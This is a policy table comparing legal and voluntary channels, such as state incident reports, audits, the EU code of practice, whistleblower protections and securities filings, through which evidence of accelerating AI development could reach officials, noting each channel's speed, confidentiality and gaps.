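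| Route | Who tells whom | How fast | Secrecy | Gap for evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | Developer tells the state | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | California exempts reports from records requests and will publish yearly totals | A speed-up without harm or deception is not an incident |
| California's internal-use summaries | Large developer tells the emergency office | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Only officials who need to know | The summary need not mention pace, and officials have no express permission to pass it on |
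| Illinois audits | Auditor tells the developer, which gives the state the full report on request | Yearly from 2028 | The public gets a high-level summary | The audit may not cover pace, and could come a year late |
| EU code of practice | Developer tells the AI Office | When it updates its safety framework | Mostly confidential | The forecast shows acceleration only indirectly, and models used only for research may be exempt |
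| California's whistleblower rules | Risk staff tell officials or managers | No deadline | Confidential | Evaluators and contractors have no protection |
| US trade-secret immunity | Any individual tells an American official or a lawyer | No deadline | The disclosure must be in confidence | It requires a suspected violation of law and doesn't bar contract claims |
| Securities law | Company tells investors; any individual can tell the SEC | Four business days for listed events | Filings are public; tips are confidential | Pace is not a listed event, and unlisted companies file nothing |
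| White House Accord | Auditor tells a board committee | No date for finishing | The company decides | Nobody has to tell the government or the public |
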